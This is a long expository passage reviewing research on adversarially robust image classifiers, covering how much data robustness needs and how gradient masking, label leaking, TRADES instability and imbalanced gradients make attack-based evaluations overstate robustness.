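Training on one example gives almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. The formula puts the transition at 16 examples, and doubling ε would quadruple that number.

The lower bound by Schmidt and colleagues covers every learning algorithm, not only averaging. After n noisy examples, even the best estimate of θ has small entries, typically of size √(n/(σ² + n)). With one example and σ = 10, that is about 0.1. If no entry of the estimate exceeds ε, an attacker who knows the same examples can subtract the estimate from every image of class +1 and add it to every image of class −1. Given what the learner knows, the two classes then look identical, so no classifier can do better than chance.

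In the numerical case, if the entries of θ come from a standard normal distribution, all 160,000 entries of the estimate stay below 0.5 with a probability of about 92%. Every algorithm therefore has an expected robust error of at least 46% after one example. With two examples, that probability and the resulting lower bound on the error are practically zero, although averaging needs about 25 examples. The upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed grow with d at the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, but their constants differ greatly. For CIFAR-10, √d is only 55, so the theory predicts the direction of the effect for real photographs but not the number of images needed.

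### The experiment

To test the prediction, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each larger subset contained all the images of the smaller ones, so a difference in accuracy between two sizes comes from the added images and not from two unrelated draws. SVHN was especially useful because it has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show where the accuracies level off.

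For each subset, they trained some networks on clean images and others with several training budgets, ε_train. They then tested every network with several test budgets, ε_test. The test attack was always PGD with 20 steps, while the training attack had 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With k steps, the step size was 2.5ε/k, so a budget of 8/255 would give steps of 2/255 in a ten-step attack and 1/255 in a twenty-step attack. When the training and test budgets were equal, the test attack therefore matched the training attack on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 and SVHN it took twice as many steps, each half as long.

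On all three datasets, models needed considerably more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on clean images. On SVHN, accuracy under attack was still rising with more data after clean accuracy had levelled off. These results agree with the predicted direction. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly, which would explain why no method of the time exceeded 50% accuracy under attack on that dataset.

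They also used the measure to test the thresholding layer, which reduced the number of images needed on MNIST. This fixed layer replaces the network's first layer and has two outputs for each pixel x, ReLU(x − t) and ReLU(x − (1 − t)), where ReLU sets negative values to zero and t is the threshold. With t = 0.1, both outputs for a black pixel stay at zero unless an attack raises the pixel by more than 0.1.

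### Selecting the best result for each condition

Each point on the curves of accuracy against training-set size is the best result over all values of ε_train and all model sizes for that number of images and ε_test. Schmidt and colleagues took the best result because they wanted to know what accuracy a dataset allows, rather than how one network performs. If they had fixed ε_train, a low accuracy might have come from a poor choice of ε_train instead of a shortage of images.

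Because of this choice, the clean and adversarial accuracies plotted at the same number of images usually belong to different networks, and there may be no single network that achieves both. The best clean accuracy usually came from training on clean images, while the best accuracy under attack came from the largest ε_train for almost every ε_test.

Since the largest ε_train did best, an even larger one might have done better. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, tested two training budgets on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack at 8/255. Plain adversarial training reached 48.12% accuracy under attack with a training budget of 8/255 and 48.95% with 12/255, although clean accuracy fell from 83.92% to 76.08%. With TRADES, the larger training budget lowered accuracy under attack from 48.18% to 45.40%. The best ε_train can therefore be larger than ε_test for one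 method but not for another, so a fair comparison has to search a wide enough range for each.

Selecting on the test images also biases the plotted values upwards, as choosing a checkpoint that way does. Schmidt and colleagues describe no validation set, and they call the values in their thresholding comparison the "best test set accuracy". The bias largely cancels in comparisons between training-set sizes if each size has the same number of candidates, and it is small when one candidate is clearly best. It therefore can't explain the large effects in this experiment, but it could explain a difference of a few tenths of a point.

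Selecting on a validation set would remove that bias, but it would still favor networks on which the attack misses more adversarial examples. Suppose that three networks all have a robust accuracy of 40%, but their measured accuracies are 41%, 42% and 46%. An experimenter who selects the network with the highest measured accuracy will pick the third on any sufficiently large set of images. The more networks the experimenter tries, the more likely it is that the accuracy of one of them is greatly overestimated.

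### Unequal overestimates

The same problem affects comparisons between conditions. With robust accuracy R and overestimate O, as in the generalisation gap, the measured difference between conditions A and B is

(R_A − R_B) + (O_A − O_B).

If accuracy under the attack overestimates robust accuracy by the same amount in two conditions, however large, the difference between them is unchanged, but unequal overestimates can reverse their order even when they are small. Suppose condition A has a robust accuracy of 40% and condition B has 39%, but accuracy under the attack is 42% for A and 45% for B. A is one point better but appears three points worse, because its robust accuracy is overestimated by 2 points and B's by 6. More test images or training runs would not correct this error and would make the wrong result look more certain.

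The condition with the higher measured accuracy is actually more robust only if its lead is larger than the difference between its overestimate and the other condition's. Experimenters rarely know that difference, but they can ask whether the condition they vary is likely to affect the attack. The thresholding layer might. For a black pixel below the threshold, both of the layer's outputs are constant, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. This is harmless if the test budget is no larger than the threshold, because no allowed change to that pixel has any effect. With a larger budget, pushing the pixel past the threshold could change the predicted label, but PGD has no gradient to follow. The layer could then increase both robust accuracy and the amount by which the test overestimates it.

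Dong and colleagues found a complete reversal when they compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, TRADES and two newer methods, GAIRAT and MART. GAIRAT weights each image in the loss by how quickly the training attack fools the network on it. By its formula, an image gets almost full weight if the attack succeeds at once, half if it takes five of the ten steps, and almost none if it takes all ten. MART is similar to TRADES but puts more emphasis on images for which the network gives the true label a low probability.

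The table compares the four methods under PGD with 10 and 1,000 steps, under AutoAttack, and under Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the model's output scores. The 10-step PGD used the same number of steps, step size and budget as the training attack.

| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack | Square Attack | PGD (10 steps) minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
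| Plain adversarial training | 52.07% | 51.04% | 48.12% | 56.19% | 3.95 |
| GAIRAT | 59.51% | 59.33% | 32.34% | 41.98% | 27.17 |
| TRADES | 52.56% | 51.75% | 48.58% | 55.20% | 3.98 |
| MART | 53.81% | 53.39% | 46.57% | 52.76% | 7.24 |

GAIRAT scores 7.4 points higher than plain adversarial training under the training attack, but 15.8 points lower under AutoAttack. MART is slightly better than TRADES under the training attack and worse under AutoAttack. The last column gives a lower bound on each overestimate, since AutoAttack can miss perturbations too. The overestimate is nearly the same for plain adversarial training and TRADES, so the training attack compares those two about as well as AutoAttack does. Running PGD for a hundred times as many steps hardly changes GAIRAT's accuracy, but its accuracy is much lower under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

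### When the training images change the overestimate

The training method differed in those comparisons. When Dong and colleagues varied only the training images, the overestimate still changed.

They began by ranking the training images by "learning stability", the share of epochs in which the network labels an image correctly under attack. An image the network gets right in 40 of 160 epochs has a stability of 0.25. They averaged the ranks over ten training runs on CIFAR-10 to make the ranking reliable. Images with low stability tend to be ambiguous even to people, and the researchers call them low-quality. The term applies only to adversarial training, because the same images help ordinary training.

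They then removed a growing share of the training images, either at random or starting with the lowest-quality ones, and trained a new network each time. Both versions remove the same number of images, so a difference between them comes from which images are missing. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and compared the best accuracy each network reached during training so that robust overfitting would not affect the comparison.

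Removing images at random quickly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, but removing low-quality images did not. With plain adversarial training, leaving out the lowest-ranked 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet lowered this accuracy by less than one point. Removing these images also considerably reduced the difference between accuracy under ten-step PGD and under AutoAttack, while removing images at random left it about the same.

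The effect is large enough to change whether the 10,000 lowest-quality images of CIFAR-10, a fifth of its training set, appear to make a network more robust. In five repeated runs, networks trained on all the images were about two points more accurate under PGD, with either 10 or 1,000 steps, than networks trained without those images. Under Square Attack and RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs, and under AutoAttack it was sometimes negative. In the paper's comparison by training budget, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.12% with the full training set and 48.24% without the low-quality fifth. An experimenter who used only the training attack would have concluded that these images help, when most or all of the apparent gain came from overestimating robustness.

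This finding is mostly reassuring for Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, because their subsets were random and random removal left the gap between PGD and AutoAttack about the same. Unequal overestimates are therefore unlikely to explain their result, at least if networks from 2018 behave like those from 2021. The risk is greater when the added images differ in kind from the originals, such as newly collected photographs or images generated by a model.

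Dong and colleagues suspect that ambiguous images make PGD less reliable because they lie close to the boundary between classes, so the boxes around images of different classes overlap and the loss becomes harder to maximise. To test this, they added 500 low-quality images to a training set of 10,000 high-quality ones. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack grew only a little when the added images were all airplanes or all ships. It grew substantially when they added both airplanes and ships, which often look alike, but not when they added airplanes and horses. This supports the idea that conflicts between similar classes are involved, though the experiment covers only a few classes on one dataset.

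The effect of removing data also depends on model size. In a series of increasingly deep wide residual networks, removing the lowest-quality fifth of the images helped less as depth increased and eventually hurt. An image can therefore be harmful to a small network and useful to a large one, so a data experiment at one network size may not predict the result at another.

### More data against weak and strong attacks

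*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020), a theoretical paper, appears to contradict the finding that more data helps, but it uses a different measure. Its gap is the difference in test loss on unperturbed data between an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one. This shows how much adversarial training worsens performance on clean data, not how accurate the model is under attack.

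Their main example again has two noisy classes, and a single-pixel version shows how it works. The pixel averages μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1, with noise of standard deviation σ. The model has one weight w between −1 and 1, and its loss is −ywx for pixel value x and class y, so a larger margin always means a lower loss. An attacker with budget ε raises this loss by ε|w|.

Let a be the average of yx over the training examples. Ordinary training sets w to 1 if a is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Adversarial training does the same when |a| is larger than ε, but otherwise sets w to 0, because any other weight would give a higher training loss under attack. With few examples, a varies widely, so |a| often exceeds ε by chance, usually with a having the correct sign. With many examples, a is close to μ, so adversarial training sets w to 1 if ε is smaller than μ and to 0 if ε is larger.

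The expected losses below are for μ = 1 and σ = 2, the values Chen and colleagues use in their illustration. The last column gives the loss when the attacker's test budget is also 1.5.

| Training examples | Clean loss, ordinary training | Clean loss, ε = 0.5 | Clean loss, ε = 1.5 | Loss under attack, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.37 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.30 | 0.17 |
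| 16 | −0.95 | −0.84 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| 64 | −1.00 | −0.98 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

As training data is added, the gap between adversarial and ordinary training at ε = 0.5 grows from 0.01 to 0.11, then shrinks to 0.02. At ε = 1.5, it grows from 0.09 to 0.98. Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. More data eventually closes the gap in clean loss if the attack is weaker than the signal, but every added example widens it if the attack is stronger.

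The loss under attack at ε = 1.5 instead falls steadily as the training set grows. More data thus makes this model worse on clean images but better by the criterion it was trained on. Even this lower loss is weak evidence of better accuracy, because a weight near zero keeps the loss low by barely distinguishing the classes. The theory therefore doesn't conflict with the experiment on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which measured accuracy under attack.

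Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) track the clean loss of the adversarially trained model itself in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*. They find that more data lowers this loss when the attack is weak and, after a possible short improvement, raises it when the attack is strong. They also describe a middle range, with ε just below μ, in which the loss falls, rises and falls again. This last result needs caution because the rule for setting the weight follows directly from the training problem as they define it, and under that rule the expected clean loss falls with every added example whenever ε is below μ.

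### Experiments on the scale of data and models

Later experiments use far more training data, but not all of them measure accuracy under a gradient attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six kinds of black-box test, which need no access to the model's weights: random perturbations, two types of geometric mask laid over the image, inserted objects, common corruptions such as noise, and changes of artistic style. They did not limit the size of the change. They measured the attack success rate, the share of images that the model classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it.

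On average, the success rate fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data, with the fitted line running from about 36% at 1.2 million images to about 23% at 22 billion. It fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. These trends come from existing models that differed in several ways at once, so they don't isolate the effect of data or model size. Models with more data also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59, and architectures and training methods varied. DINOv2-G had the lowest rate, at 10.3%, with a smaller but more carefully selected training set than some models that did slightly worse.

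These tests do not use the model's gradients to search for the worst change to each image, so misleading gradients cannot distort the comparison. For the same reason, they do not show how the models would rank under PGD. The success rates also need converting before they can be compared with accuracies. A model with 80% clean accuracy and a success rate of 25% still gets 60% of all images right, not counting images that the change happens to correct. With 90% clean accuracy and the same success rate, a model gets 67.5% right.

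Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier CIFAR-10 experiments as evidence of how scale affects robustness to gradient attacks. Researchers trained wide residual networks on large sets of generated images, then tested them with AutoAttack and with 40-step PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, so the test didn't depend on plain PGD alone. Accuracy under attack rose with both network size and the amount of data. The researchers' extrapolation of this trend levels off at 90%, though none of their networks came near that figure. Part of the reason for the plateau is that some perturbed images become invalid and mislead people too. A "wrong" answer on those images may be reasonable, and neither more data nor a larger network should be expected to remove it.

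## When does the training attack overstate robustness?

Adversarial training can raise adversarial test accuracy without raising robust accuracy, by reshaping the loss so that the attack no longer finds the harmful perturbations. Researchers call this gradient masking when the model's gradients lead the attack away from these perturbations.

### How an attack can miss the peak

A loss that depends on a single pixel is enough to show the problem. Suppose the attacker may shift the pixel by any amount t between −8 and 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. For positive t the loss is

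L(t) = 0.2 + 0.8t − 0.1t²,

and for negative t it falls towards zero. The loss is 0.2 on the clean image, rises to 1.8 at t = 4, halfway to the edge of the allowed set, and is back at 0.2 at the edge. With two classes, the label is wrong wherever the loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. That is the case for every t from about 0.7 to 7.3.

FGSM computes one gradient, which is 0.8 at t = 0. It correctly raises the pixel value, but the full step of 8 takes it past the peak, to a point where the loss is 0.2 and the label is right. PGD with steps of 2 moves first to t = 2, where the loss is 1.4, and then to t = 4, where the loss peaks at 1.8. The gradient there is zero, so PGD stays at the peak, where the label is wrong. A test with FGSM would count this image as correctly classified, although the model mislabels it for more than 40% of the allowed values of t.

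If training also uses FGSM, it has almost nothing left to correct, because the loss at t = 8 is as low as on the clean image and training never measures the loss at the peak, t = 4. Training with PGD would keep finding the peak and lowering it.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, describe the general case. A flexible enough network can reach a very low loss on FGSM images in two different ways. Either the loss is low everywhere in the box, or

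L at the FGSM point ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y),

as with 0.2 and 1.8 in the example. They call the second solution degenerate. It is possible because the weights determine both the labels and the gradients that the attack follows. They compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour that its designer did not intend.

A single gradient can be a poor guide even without masking. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many starting points and found that some of the resulting perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image. Larger perturbations also aligned less closely with that gradient.

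### Label leaking

An early attempt to use adversarial training on ImageNet produced accuracies that could not have been robust accuracies. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on batches of 32 images, half of which they replaced with attacked versions. They drew a new budget of up to 16 (on the scale from 0 to 255) for each image, because networks trained at one fixed budget had become robust only to that budget. They tested the network on 50,000 images it had not seen.

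They compared FGSM with another one-step attack, which moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely and does not need the true label. The table shows accuracy under the training attack and under a version of the least-likely-class attack that takes many small steps. The networks come from slightly different training runs.

| Training attack | Test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
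|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class, one step | the same | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| Least likely class, one step | many steps | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

When FGSM was used in both training and testing, the network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the 88.7% measured on attacked images overstates robust accuracy by at least 12.1 points.

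Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to what they call label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and then changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the change carries information about the label. A network trained on many such images can learn to use that information. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an attacked image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it. They found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3 in the MNIST network that Goodfellow and his co-authors had trained with FGSM. Nobody had noticed the leak because attacked images still caused more errors than clean ones at nearly all budgets.

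In their experiments, the effect vanished with attacks that don't use the true label, and they recommended such attacks for testing. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation because label leaking also appeared in its experiments when the attack had no access to the true labels. It attributes the effect to the shape of the loss instead. A measure of agreement between gradients at clean and attacked images turned slightly negative at some small budgets, which suggests that the attack's step lowers the loss instead of raising it. The one-pixel example has this shape, with a gradient of 0.8 at the clean image and −0.8 at the edge. The two explanations are compatible, and a network could gain from both effects.

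Changing the attack removed the impossible figures, but the new training attack still overstated robust accuracy by about 70 points. The network scored 73.4% under that attack and 77.3% on clean images, which gave no sign of the error. But ten small steps towards the least likely class reduced a similar network's accuracy to 3.0%, and a network trained only on clean images reached 1.8% under the same steps.

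Kurakin and colleagues reported this weakness. They also observed that perturbations from many-step attacks on one network seldom fool another, and concluded that their network should still resist attackers who cannot see its weights.

### Masking in networks that looked robust

Tramèr and colleagues tested that conclusion on the same adversarially trained network, using 10,000 test images and a budget of 16/256, and found that it was wrong. One of their attacks first moves every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then uses the other half for a single gradient step. The random move takes the image away from the clean point, where the gradient might be misleading. The accuracies below are 100% minus the paper's error rates, and each gradient step moves towards the least likely class.

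| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| One gradient step (the training attack) | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 56.2% | 63.7% |
| Two gradient steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 20.0% | 35.2% |

Perturbations computed on the standard network lower its accuracy far more than those computed on Inception v4, a different network. But perturbations from Inception v4 lower the adversarially trained network's accuracy more than those computed on that network itself, so an attacker does better without using its gradients. Even a random first step works better against it than a first step along the gradient.

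Several measurements support the masking explanation. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss found by a many-step attack on the standard network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The one-step and many-step perturbations also pointed in less similar directions on the adversarially trained network, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13. The average gradient was larger in that network (0.17 against 0.10), so the one-step attack was weaker there because the gradients pointed the wrong way, not because the loss was very flat.

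The attack images had also become weaker. One-step images made on the standard Inception v3 lowered the accuracy of Inception v4 to 60.8%, whereas those made on the adversarially trained version lowered it only to 68.9%. Inception v4 was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the images. If adversarial training had only made the network resistant to strong perturbations, the images made on it would not have become weaker.

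To address this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training perturbations from other networks that were already trained, so the new network could not influence their gradients. They call this ensemble adversarial training. The accuracies below are again for Inception v3, and the last column is the lowest accuracy over 20 attacks computed on networks not used in training.

| Source of training perturbations | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst attack from other networks |
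|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| The network itself and two others | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| The network itself and three others | 56.7% | 66.6% |

The three networks rank in the opposite order under the one-step attack and under attacks from other networks. An experimenter who measured only accuracy under the training attack would have concluded that the remedy did harm. The improvement is limited, however, because the new networks did about as badly as the old one against many-step attacks, or a random step followed by a gradient step, when the attacker could use their gradients.

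### Catastrophic overfitting

Because a random first step makes a one-step attack much stronger, Tramèr and colleagues tested on MNIST whether it also makes the attack better for training. After 100 epochs, the network's accuracy was over 90% under the training attack but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps.

This is the pattern of catastrophic overfitting. The two MNIST figures are for the finished network, so they don't show whether it withstood PGD earlier in training. An experimenter can find out by running PGD on as few as 500 images after each epoch. That is enough to detect a seventy-point drop, because the sampling error is only about two points.

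Researchers still use one-step training despite these failures because it takes less compute. For each batch, FGSM needs one pass of backpropagation for the attack and one for the weights, while ten-step PGD needs ten for the attack alone. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) add penalties on properties that differ between masked and robust networks. They claim that networks trained this way perform about as well as those from multi-step training. Any fast method needs a test with a stronger attack, because a collapsed network would also have high accuracy under its own training attack.

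### Examples made from earlier checkpoints

Perturbations made on a separately trained copy of a network are normally a weaker test than those made on the network itself, but gradient masking can make them the stronger test. If the network's gradients become misleading during training, an earlier version of it may still have useful ones.

In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM for 100 epochs, saving the weights after each epoch. They then ran FGSM on every saved version and tested the best version, the one with the lowest validation loss, on the resulting images. It mislabelled images made from early versions considerably more often than images made from late ones. The usual test did not reveal this weakness because it uses only images made from the best version itself.

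They summarise the results as worst-case accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all saved versions at a given budget. They used the same idea to develop a new training method that adds perturbations from earlier versions to those from the current one. The table gives the worst-case accuracies of both methods.

| Data and training | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
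| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 87.08% | 79.25% | 56.09% | 22.87% |
| CIFAR-10, gray-box | 89.46% | 85.89% | 79.28% | 60.81% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 70.04% | 62.34% | 44.04% | 18.58% |
| CIFAR-100, gray-box | 70.84% | 66.50% | 65.43% | 67.41% |

"Worst-case" is too strong a term here, because every attack in the comparison takes a single step. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the gray-box network rises from 65.43% to 67.41% when the budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, since the larger box contains the smaller one, so the attacks must be missing harmful perturbations at 16/255. The 79.28% on CIFAR-10 is also suspicious, because it is well above the 70.69% that a much stronger model from 2023 reached under AutoAttack at the same budget. Vivek and colleagues therefore showed convincingly that the FGSM-trained networks were weaker than they looked, but they did not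 show that their own networks were robust.

### TRADES: one recipe, two outcomes

Multi-step attacks are harder to defeat, but they can also overstate robustness. TRADES, for example, usually trains with a ten-step attack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with identical settings, the random seed alone can determine whether training produces an ordinary network or one with masked gradients.

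TRADES minimises

loss on the clean image + β · (difference between the predictions on the clean and the perturbed image),

where β is the weight of the second term and the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions are apart. The training attack looks for the perturbation that makes this difference largest. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with ordinary ten-step PGD. That test is close to the training attack but maximises a different loss.

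Two runs with β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1 gave these accuracies:

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network has higher accuracy than the regular one on clean images and under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only about half as high. Selecting by PGD accuracy would therefore pick the unstable network. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks on the regular network and by far the strongest on the unstable one. This suggests gradient masking, because harmful perturbations exist but the unstable network's gradients do not lead to them.

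Li and colleagues then varied the settings on CIFAR-100, with ten runs for each combination. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points above its accuracy under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten.

| β | Batch 128, rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
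| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A small β, a small batch and a high learning rate all raise the risk that the training attack overstates robustness. At β = 3, a single change of learning rate can take this from never happening to always happening. Settings with no observed failures deserve some caution, because a setting that fails in a quarter of all runs would still produce ten good runs in a row about 6% of the time.

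The number of classes seems to matter too. At β = 1 and a batch size of 256, one of six runs was unstable on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), compared with all ten runs on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The two datasets have images of the same size and kind, so the comparison is fair. On Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), two of three runs were unstable at β = 1 and all three at β = 3, but three runs are very few.

These runs kept the learning rate constant. When Li and colleagues lowered it during training, as most experimenters do, runs with β = 3 and β = 6 were stable, but all three runs with β = 1 still failed. Average accuracy under PGD was almost the same for β = 1, 3 and 6, at 28.8%, 28.5% and 29.4%, so β would have seemed to make no difference if they had used PGD alone. Under AutoAttack, average accuracy was 4.8%, 22.9% and 24.4%.

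To detect masking during training, they measured how much further the loss could rise within the box if it kept the slope it had where the attack ended. In the one-pixel example, this quantity is 0 at the peak. Where FGSM lands, the gradient is −0.8 and the far end of the box is 16 away, so the quantity is 12.8. In the unstable runs, it jumped within a single epoch, while accuracy under PGD barely changed. In some epochs, the network was also more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones, as with label leaking.

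Some runs recovered without help, after an unusually large change in the weights. Li and colleagues tried to imitate that change by adding random noise to the images in the next ten batches whenever their measure crossed a threshold. When they repeated the unstable runs with this repair and the same seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the level of the regular runs. Accuracy under PGD, the usual measure, fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, so the repair made the networks worse by that measure.

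### Imbalanced gradients

An attack can also go astray when the gradient of each part of its loss is accurate but the sum is misleading. Many attacks maximise the margin loss

z_max − z_y,

where z_y is the network's score for the true class and z_max is the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds when this is positive. It can get there by lowering the score of the true class or by raising the score of a wrong one, and the gradient adds up both effects.

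*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a single input value that starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right quickly lowers the correct class's score, while moving left slowly raises the wrong class's score. If the gradients for these two effects are, say, +3 and −1, their sum is +2, so the attack moves right. But the correct class's score soon stops falling, and the input is still classified correctly when it reaches 2. At −2 the wrong class would have had the higher score, so an attack that only tried to raise that score would have moved left and succeeded.

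Their attack therefore works in two stages. For the first 20 of 100 steps it uses only one of the margin loss's two terms, alternating between them from one restart to the next, then switches to the full loss. They compared it with PGD, also with 100 steps and with five restarts, on 17 published types of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Adversarial interpolation was the most accurate under PGD, with 73.05%. The two-stage attack lowered this to 45.07% and AutoAttack to 36.46%, which puts the method fifteenth out of 17. Feature scattering, second under PGD with 69.35%, fell to 36.65% under AutoAttack. PGD had already used far more steps than a normal training attack, but extra steps in the wrong direction did not correct the overestimate.

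Both methods use label smoothing, as does a third method with a similar drop. Label smoothing trains a network to give the true class a high probability instead of 100%, and all other classes the same small probability instead of zero. Ma and colleagues suspected that this flattens the scores of the wrong classes, so that the gradient of the true class's score dominates. To test this, they trained the same type of network with and without smoothing.

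| Training | PGD | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Clean images, label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Plain adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Plain adversarial training, label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing appears to add 5.8 points to plain adversarial training, but the gain disappears under the two-stage attack. The network trained on clean images is an even clearer case, since smoothing gave it almost 11% accuracy under PGD but no measurable robustness under the two-stage attack. This experiment changes only the smoothing, so it is better evidence of a cause than the comparison of 17 networks, which differ in many ways. However, other methods with imbalanced gradients do not use label smoothing. Ma and colleagues suggest that some of them affect the scores of the wrong classes in a similar way, but they did not test those explanations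 separately.

### The usual size of the overestimate

For plain adversarial training with multi-step PGD, the overestimate has usually been much smaller. The table compares accuracy under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack for five of the networks that Ma and colleagues tested. The difference is again a lower bound on the overestimate.

| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Difference in points |
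|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.45% | 0.87 |
| Plain adversarial training, stopped early | 55.80% | 52.34% | 3.46 |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.54% | 2.44 |
| AWP | 63.45% | 60.05% | 3.40 |
| MART | 55.84% | 50.94% | 4.90 |

The true overestimates are probably not much larger. Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own, and accuracy on these five networks fell by at most 0.05 points. The two sets share the other two attacks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

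The PGD in this table is stronger than a typical training attack, so testing with the training attack itself would overstate robustness somewhat more. Dong and colleagues, for example, found a gap of about four points for plain adversarial training and TRADES. The regular TRADES runs on CIFAR-100 had a similar gap of 4.3 points, but their accuracy under AutoAttack was only 20.1%, so PGD overstated it by about a fifth.

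The one-pixel example suggests why multi-step training holds up better. A network can defeat FGSM with a misleading gradient at one point for each image, but to defeat PGD its gradients must be misleading along a whole path, which changes with each random start. The multi-step failures described so far came from methods that change the training loss or its labels, such as TRADES, GAIRAT and label smoothing. These are only a handful of cases, but they are a reason to be more suspicious of a gain in accuracy under PGD when a new method changes the loss.

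The modest figures also depend on the test using the same norm as the training. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) presents an attack that relies on a ReLU network being exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions. The attack computes the smallest harmful perturbation in one region at a time, rather than climbing the loss, and searches a few hundred regions near the image. When the paper applied it under the ℓ2 norm to networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, it found that PGD and other established attacks had overestimated their robustness, in some cases by a large margin.

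## How can one tell whether the attack was strong enough?

To check an adversarial test accuracy, an experimenter can search harder for harmful perturbations within the same budget. If the accuracy falls, the original attack was too weak. If it stays the same, there may be few harmful perturbations left to find, or the harder search may be failing for the same reason as the original attack.

### What each kind of effort adds

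Extra steps help mostly at the start of a run. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on a CIFAR-10 network that earlier researchers had trained with additional unlabelled images. Successful attacks typically took three steps, and the average was under five.

Restarts added little on the same network. Doldo and colleagues let PGD restart from a new random point whenever it got stuck, within a total of 500 steps, which lowered accuracy only from 62.02% to 61.92%. Restarts can matter far more when the loss is jagged. RobustBench lists a network whose layers set all but their largest activations to zero, so a tiny change in the image can switch parts of the network on or off. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% after evaluators ran one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks and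 restarted AutoAttack's random search 30 times.

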